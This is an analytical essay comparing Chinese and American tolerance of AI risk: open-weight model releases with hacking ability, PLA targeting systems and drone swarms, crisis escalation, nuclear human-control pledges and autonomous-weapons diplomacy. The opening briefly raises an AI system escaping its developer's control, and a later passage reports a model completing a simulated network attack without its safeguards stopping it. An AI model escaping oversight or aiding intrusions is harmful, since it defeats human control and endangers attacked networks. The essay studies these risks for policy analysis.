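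Whether Chinese or American developers pose the greater risk depends on the type of harm. For hacking and fraud, release matters most because criminals need access to a model, so Chinese practice is more worrying. But a system can escape its developer's control before it is released, and that danger is greatest at the companies with the most capable models, which are American. Drexel and Kelley's claim that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China is therefore hard to defend for frontier models in 2026, though good evidence supports a narrower claim about the misuse of released models.

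### Company conduct as evidence of state tolerance

Beijing didn't stop companies from releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, infers in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials "did not view the open distribution" of these models as an unacceptable risk. That inference is sound if officials could have intervened and knew what the models could do. They clearly could have intervened, but it is less certain that they knew this much, because the tests that Chinese law requires are mostly about content, and a model can pass them without anyone having measured its hacking skills.

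Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence for Webster's view. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. They reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it. Beijing could have asked for a delay, but Moonshot published the weights anyway. The danger had been publicly reported, though officials may have distrusted a foreign test or thought four days was too little time to act.

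The US government intervened twice that summer over models with strong hacking skills, so it was less tolerant of this risk than the Chinese government. Intervention was also much easier with closed models, because the developer could comply with an order after release. With open models, the Chinese government would have had to act before release, based on a forecast of the risk.

Chinese developers put effort into training models to refuse requests when the state insists on it. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The company evidently focused on the language regulators would check. If Beijing cared as much about exploits as about banned political content, it could make developers train models to refuse those requests too, but so far it has chosen not to. That choice is better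 evidence of the state's priorities than any company's decision to publish a model, though it can't show whether officials accept the danger or underestimate it.

Differences between companies limit what anyone can infer about the state. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire and staged a release, while DeepSeek published nothing on risk policy until December, though both operate under the same government. Similarly, xAI's failing grade doesn't show how much risk the US government accepts, since Anthropic, another American company, came first in the same index.

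Beijing's position may also be changing. Jamestown expects "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier open models. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had limited Kimi's help with hacking. Concordia AI also judged that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end the release of open weights.

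## How the Chinese military weighs the risks of AI

The PLA's AI systems are secret, so analysts can't download and test them as they can a Chinese company's open model. To judge how much risk the PLA would accept, they have to rely on its journals and procurement notices, its behaviour in past crises, and the statements of Chinese diplomats. The risks are harms that commanders don't intend, such as a weapon hitting the wrong target, a system failing in battle, or a clash turning into a war because machines act faster than anyone can stop them.

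### From finding a target to striking it

Intelligentization is the last of three overlapping stages in the PLA's modernisation. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization linked them through networks. Intelligentization uses AI to analyse the data on those networks and to automate weapons and decisions. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) points out that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for fighting an intelligentized war.

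Chinese military officers and engineers write about AI often. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, mostly from 16 academic journals. Many of the articles were about the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers working on target recognition, for example, train software to spot small objects from a drone, tell what an enemy radar is doing or follow a ship. Four air force researchers tried to predict whether an approaching drone was meant to scout, attack or act as a decoy, so that defenders would not waste missiles.

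In January 2025, two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a decision-support system in the PLA Daily. Commanders would issue a list of targets without choosing the weapons. Software would work out which weapons could hit each target and how much damage they would do, then assign the strikes by itself, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

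PLA writers also want swarms of cheap drones that share sensor data and divide up tasks. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) were testing swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones. At that scale, nobody can approve each strike. If 200 drones found a target in the same minute, the operator would have 0.3 seconds for each decision. The operator would have to approve a list of targets or an area in advance and leave the rest to the software.

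Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperating machines in PLA publications, with no concrete applications or results. They found far more reports of units using AI for logistics, such as managing warehouses. The television report came after the articles they reviewed, but a demonstration by university researchers is still far from a swarm that a combat unit can use.

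### Nine thousand requests

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, documents in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The PLA published these requests in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers focused on those related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

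Some requests were for software to support strategic decisions by collecting news, social media and business data and predicting unrest or political tension abroad. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, counter satellites, recognise people by face or gait, and make deepfakes. One called for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

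After the military requests a system, a company still has to build it and pass the tests, and a unit has to receive it and train with it. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the requests were for prototypes and experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. A long list of requests can be a sign of weakness as well as ambition, because an army asks for what it lacks.

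The figure of 9,000 also needs some care because it includes requests for virtual reality, data storage and factory robots but leaves out classified purchases. The researchers did not count how many requests dealt with each military task. They used a language model to help pick out the AI-related notices and to translate them, then checked a large subset by hand. Other analysts cannot easily check the quotations because the notices are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually.

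The PLA's requests for targeting systems show that it wants faster decisions and is willing to experiment, but they do not show how often commanders would tolerate errors. Experimenting with cheap prototypes can be a cautious way to find out what fails, as long as the failed prototypes do not reach combat units.

### Why the PLA might accept more risk

CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same three researchers, warns that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI in place of weak and inexperienced officers. It says that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-moving war. The PLA itself uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few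 of its officers have had a chance to learn in combat.

China's leaders have reason to doubt their officers' loyalty as well as their skill. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that leaders could turn to AI-assisted command to overcome disloyalty if corruption at the top continues.

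The evidence for distrust is strong, but the analysts are predicting when they write "may be tempted" and "could." They also need to show that using more AI means accepting more risk, because an inexperienced officer who takes good advice from a machine will make fewer mistakes. The danger increases if the machine is worse than the officer or if nobody checks it. It may also increase if the machine is better on average, because officers make different mistakes, while copies of one program can all fail in the same way at once, as Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan.

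FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* argues that subordinates filter bad news out of their reports to suit their superiors, so Xi may not know how ready the PLA is or how well its AI works. If engineers train planning software on those reports, its forecasts will repeat the same distortions. FPRI compares this with Russia's misjudgements before it invaded Ukraine.

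FPRI gives no example of a PLA system trained on falsified reports, so this too is a prediction from how the organisation works. It is plausible, but it is more a prediction that leaders will misjudge risk than that they will tolerate it. Suppose leaders will accept a targeting system that is wrong up to 5 percent of the time. A brigade tests one 200 times and it fails 20 times, but the commander reports six failures. The leaders think the error rate is 3 percent and approve the system, which they would have rejected had they known the real rate was 10 percent. As with Drexel and Kelley's argument about censorship, this counts as tolerance only if the leaders know that their reports are unreliable.

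The last argument comes from doctrine. According to *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), Chinese military theory holds that a country can exploit the opportunities a crisis creates, and official guidance from 2013 says measured escalation can help achieve political aims. China's conduct fits this doctrine. It cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and its officials did not take the US defence secretary's calls when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. American officials think Beijing combines such silence with risky manoeuvres near US forces to push them out of the area. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would be of little use if Beijing again refused to communicate.

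This doctrine depends on confidence that China can control how far a crisis goes. To apply it to AI, an analyst has to assume that leaders would treat a crisis involving autonomous systems like one involving pilots and ships' captains. Suppose leaders expect a gain of 50 from pressing their advantage in a crisis, and losing control would mean a war that does harm of 1,000. If they think the chance of losing control is 2 percent, the expected harm is 20 and they press on. If AI on both sides raises that chance to 10 percent, the expected harm is 100 and they should back down. The doctrine therefore makes China more dangerous in an AI crisis mainly if its leaders don't notice that the risk has risen.

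Leaders may send drones where they would not send a crew, because no crew dies if one is lost. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, warns that this willingness could lead to deliberate escalation, and that a malfunction could cause an accident. But a government that loses a drone is under less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a crew. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate.

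### What Chinese defence scholars worry about

Many Chinese specialists have noticed the risks. For his study of obstacles to military AI, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to building or using the technology. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 listed other affiliations or none. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state.

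The authors doubted that the PLA could protect its networks, keep communicating in an intense war or build AI that soldiers could trust. They also worried about poor data, weak sensors and inadequate testing. Many thought China was behind the United States. Some warned that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or start a war.

Bresnick's method may overstate the criticism slightly. Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticising the PLA, so he counted a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that the author thought China was weak in it. That inference is often right, but engineers also recommend work on technology that is going well. Censorship and self-censorship bias the sample the other way. He does not claim that the authors influence policy, and some of them may not know what the PLA has built in secret.

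Bresnick's article on escalation draws on more than 50 Chinese papers. Almost all of those that discuss AI's effect on escalation argue that it would make dangerous spirals harder to control. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others feared that countries would rush untested systems into service, or that unexplained behaviour in nuclear command systems could cause an accidental nuclear war. Bresnick notes that these views conflict with the official confidence about managing crises. He also says that they are not authoritative guidance, and he sees no sign of the official guidance changing.

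Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little attention to escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction in the publications they reviewed. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies drew on different kinds of papers. Most of the 16 journals in the RAND study are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing about missile guidance has no reason to discuss how wars start. Bresnick chose papers about AI's effect on future warfare, which were much more likely to cover the subject. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss these risks only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian experts.

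Even in RAND's sample, some authors worried about escalation when they wrote about the United States. NUDT researchers warned that a "hegemonic country" would find it easier to intervene abroad once it had autonomous weapons. PLA writers have also warned that their own side's AI might invent facts, that enemies might deceive it with false signals, and that commanders might stop looking at anything it does not show them. One instructor at an army college stressed that a model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so its users need clear lines of accountability.

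Most of these worries are about losing a battle because the AI fails. A military with that fear will test its systems and train its people, which also makes some accidents less likely. But that fear gives it no reason to avoid a system that works as intended and makes a crisis move too fast. The papers on escalation address that danger, but their influence on commanders is unknown.

### Whether distrust means more automation

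The Party's insistence on commanding the armed forces could make the PLA use more AI or less. Mao's rule that "the party controls the gun" still applies, and political commissars serve alongside commanders to enforce it. Stokes thinks commanders may be reluctant to rely on AI whose workings they cannot see, because they would not control what it did. He also thinks leaders may trust machines more than people, because they can program machines. In 2024 he thought it was too early to tell which would happen.

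The kind of AI that Chinese leaders want may depend on why they distrust their officers. Software that advises officers would help if they are incompetent, and the CSET researchers found many requests for it. If the problem is disloyalty, leaders would need software that monitors officers, reports directly to headquarters and limits their choices. Neither use requires a weapon that selects its own targets, so distrust is a better reason to expect more AI in headquarters than more autonomous machines in the field.

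In early 2024, press reports citing American intelligence linked a purge of the PLA to faulty missiles, and Stokes warned that corruption could also harm the PLA's AI programmes. A leader who distrusts the officials who buy his weapons has reason to distrust the weapons too, and faults in software are harder to detect than faults in missiles.

The problem is hardest when communications fail, as PLA authors expect in a major war. Under centralised command, a unit that loses contact with its superiors may have nobody authorised to decide what to do next. Western armies address this with mission command, in which superiors set the aim and limits and subordinates decide the rest. RAND's *How China Thinks About Command and Control* (2025) examines whether the PLA might adopt it. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds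 a "fundamental tension" in PLA writings, which predict that future wars will demand more and more of human decision-makers.

If the Party will not give officers that freedom, it could give it to machines. A swarm that loses its link and continues with its last orders cannot defect or negotiate with the enemy, but commanders also cannot call it off if a ceasefire begins. Leaders who cared most about control might program it to return or shut down instead, and accept that enemy jamming could then stop an attack. The behavior of PLA drones in exercises when their link fails would be much better evidence of the leaders' choice than general statements about intelligentization.

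For now, the technology limits how much the PLA can rely on AI. Stokes thought in 2024 that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy, and Nouwens describes AI-assisted command as a distant prospect. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI politically reliable, and suggest that the PLA may assume it will be. The lack of articles is a little surprising if leaders already see AI as a substitute for disloyal officers, though such research would probably be secret.

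### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest limit China has accepted on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Biden met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020 some serious defence officials in each capital suspected the other country of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. He thinks the statement was striking partly because Beijing has long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture.

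The statement requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same collection, Patricia Kim describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems, which goes further than the text. Those systems also include the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data, and the networks that carry orders. If an AI system reported a hundred incoming missiles and the president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but nearly all the information about the attack would come from the AI system.

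Shorter warning times would make this problem worse. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving some of its nuclear forces towards launch on warning, in which a country fires after detecting an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. China's leaders could adopt this posture and rely on AI to detect an attack without breaking their word.

The statement provides no way to check that either side complies. It is still believable because a Party that insists on controlling its army is unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. But because China gives up so little by making this promise, it is weak evidence of how cautious China would be with other military AI.

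### What China would ban

China says it supports limits on autonomous weapons, but it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In April 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a position paper for the same talks, they listed five basic characteristics of such a weapon:

- It is lethal.
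- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or injures regardless of conditions and targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition. A swarm of 200 drones that chose and attacked its own targets would fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back. In 2022 China repeated these characteristics in a paper that divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. China said countries could use the acceptable ones as long as they remained under human control, but control could mean anything from approving each strike to holding an off switch. Stokes calls the policy ambiguous and says it leaves China free to build such weapons if the technology matures.

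Both powers have gradually pulled back over a series of summits on responsible military AI, which are open to any government and produce non-binding documents. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, gives the number of supporters for each document.

| Summit | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
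| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 40 by late February | No | No |

In A Coruña, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should "always remain under human control" and that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. He also said China would continue to advance intelligentization while avoiding an arms race. These remarks come from the foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

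The ministry's account did not explain why China refused to sign. A Beijing Daily reporter, Jin Liang, wrote that China found principles such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead, and needed room to develop its own military AI while catching up. His article is not official policy, but the last reason he gives is unusually frank and resembles Beijing's objection to slowing down civilian AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some other countries hesitate to sign.

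Negotiations on binding rules have done no better. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This instrument may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

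CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States. Outsiders can learn little about China's intentions from a conference where other countries blocked a stronger result. A government that wanted no treaty could still sound cooperative there, because it could rely on Russia to veto one.

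### Compared with the United States

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and an American swarm of 200 drones could comply with it. But it does require tests under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The PLA has published no comparable rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a secret one or how strict such a rule would be.

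American policy also increasingly favours speed. CSET's essay quotes defence secretary Pete Hegseth's order for a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI, consistent with his January strategy on the danger of moving too slowly. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that, before the Geneva conference, Washington preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. The Pentagon had also set up a working group on the subject.

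The PLA and the American military want many of the same things. The CSET researchers compare the PLA's requests with American programmes for cheap drones, predictive maintenance and networks that connect sensors to weapons across the services. They see two differences. The PLA might rely more on AI to make up for weak officers, and it has requested software that predicts unrest and manipulates foreign opinion. The first difference is a forecast, and the second, though better documented, concerns the PLA's aims more than its tolerance for accidents.

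The United States has a longer public record of automated weapons failing than China does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot could identify and engage targets with very little human help, and its crews had only moments to overrule it. British investigators published an account of the Tornado's loss, and an American advisory panel later recommended changes to the system and how crews supervised it. The United States had accepted the risk of relying on this automation in war, and outsiders know about the failures because investigators reported them. If a Chinese air defence system made the same mistake in an exercise, the PLA would probably keep it secret, and foreign analysts might mistake the lack of reports for a good safety record.
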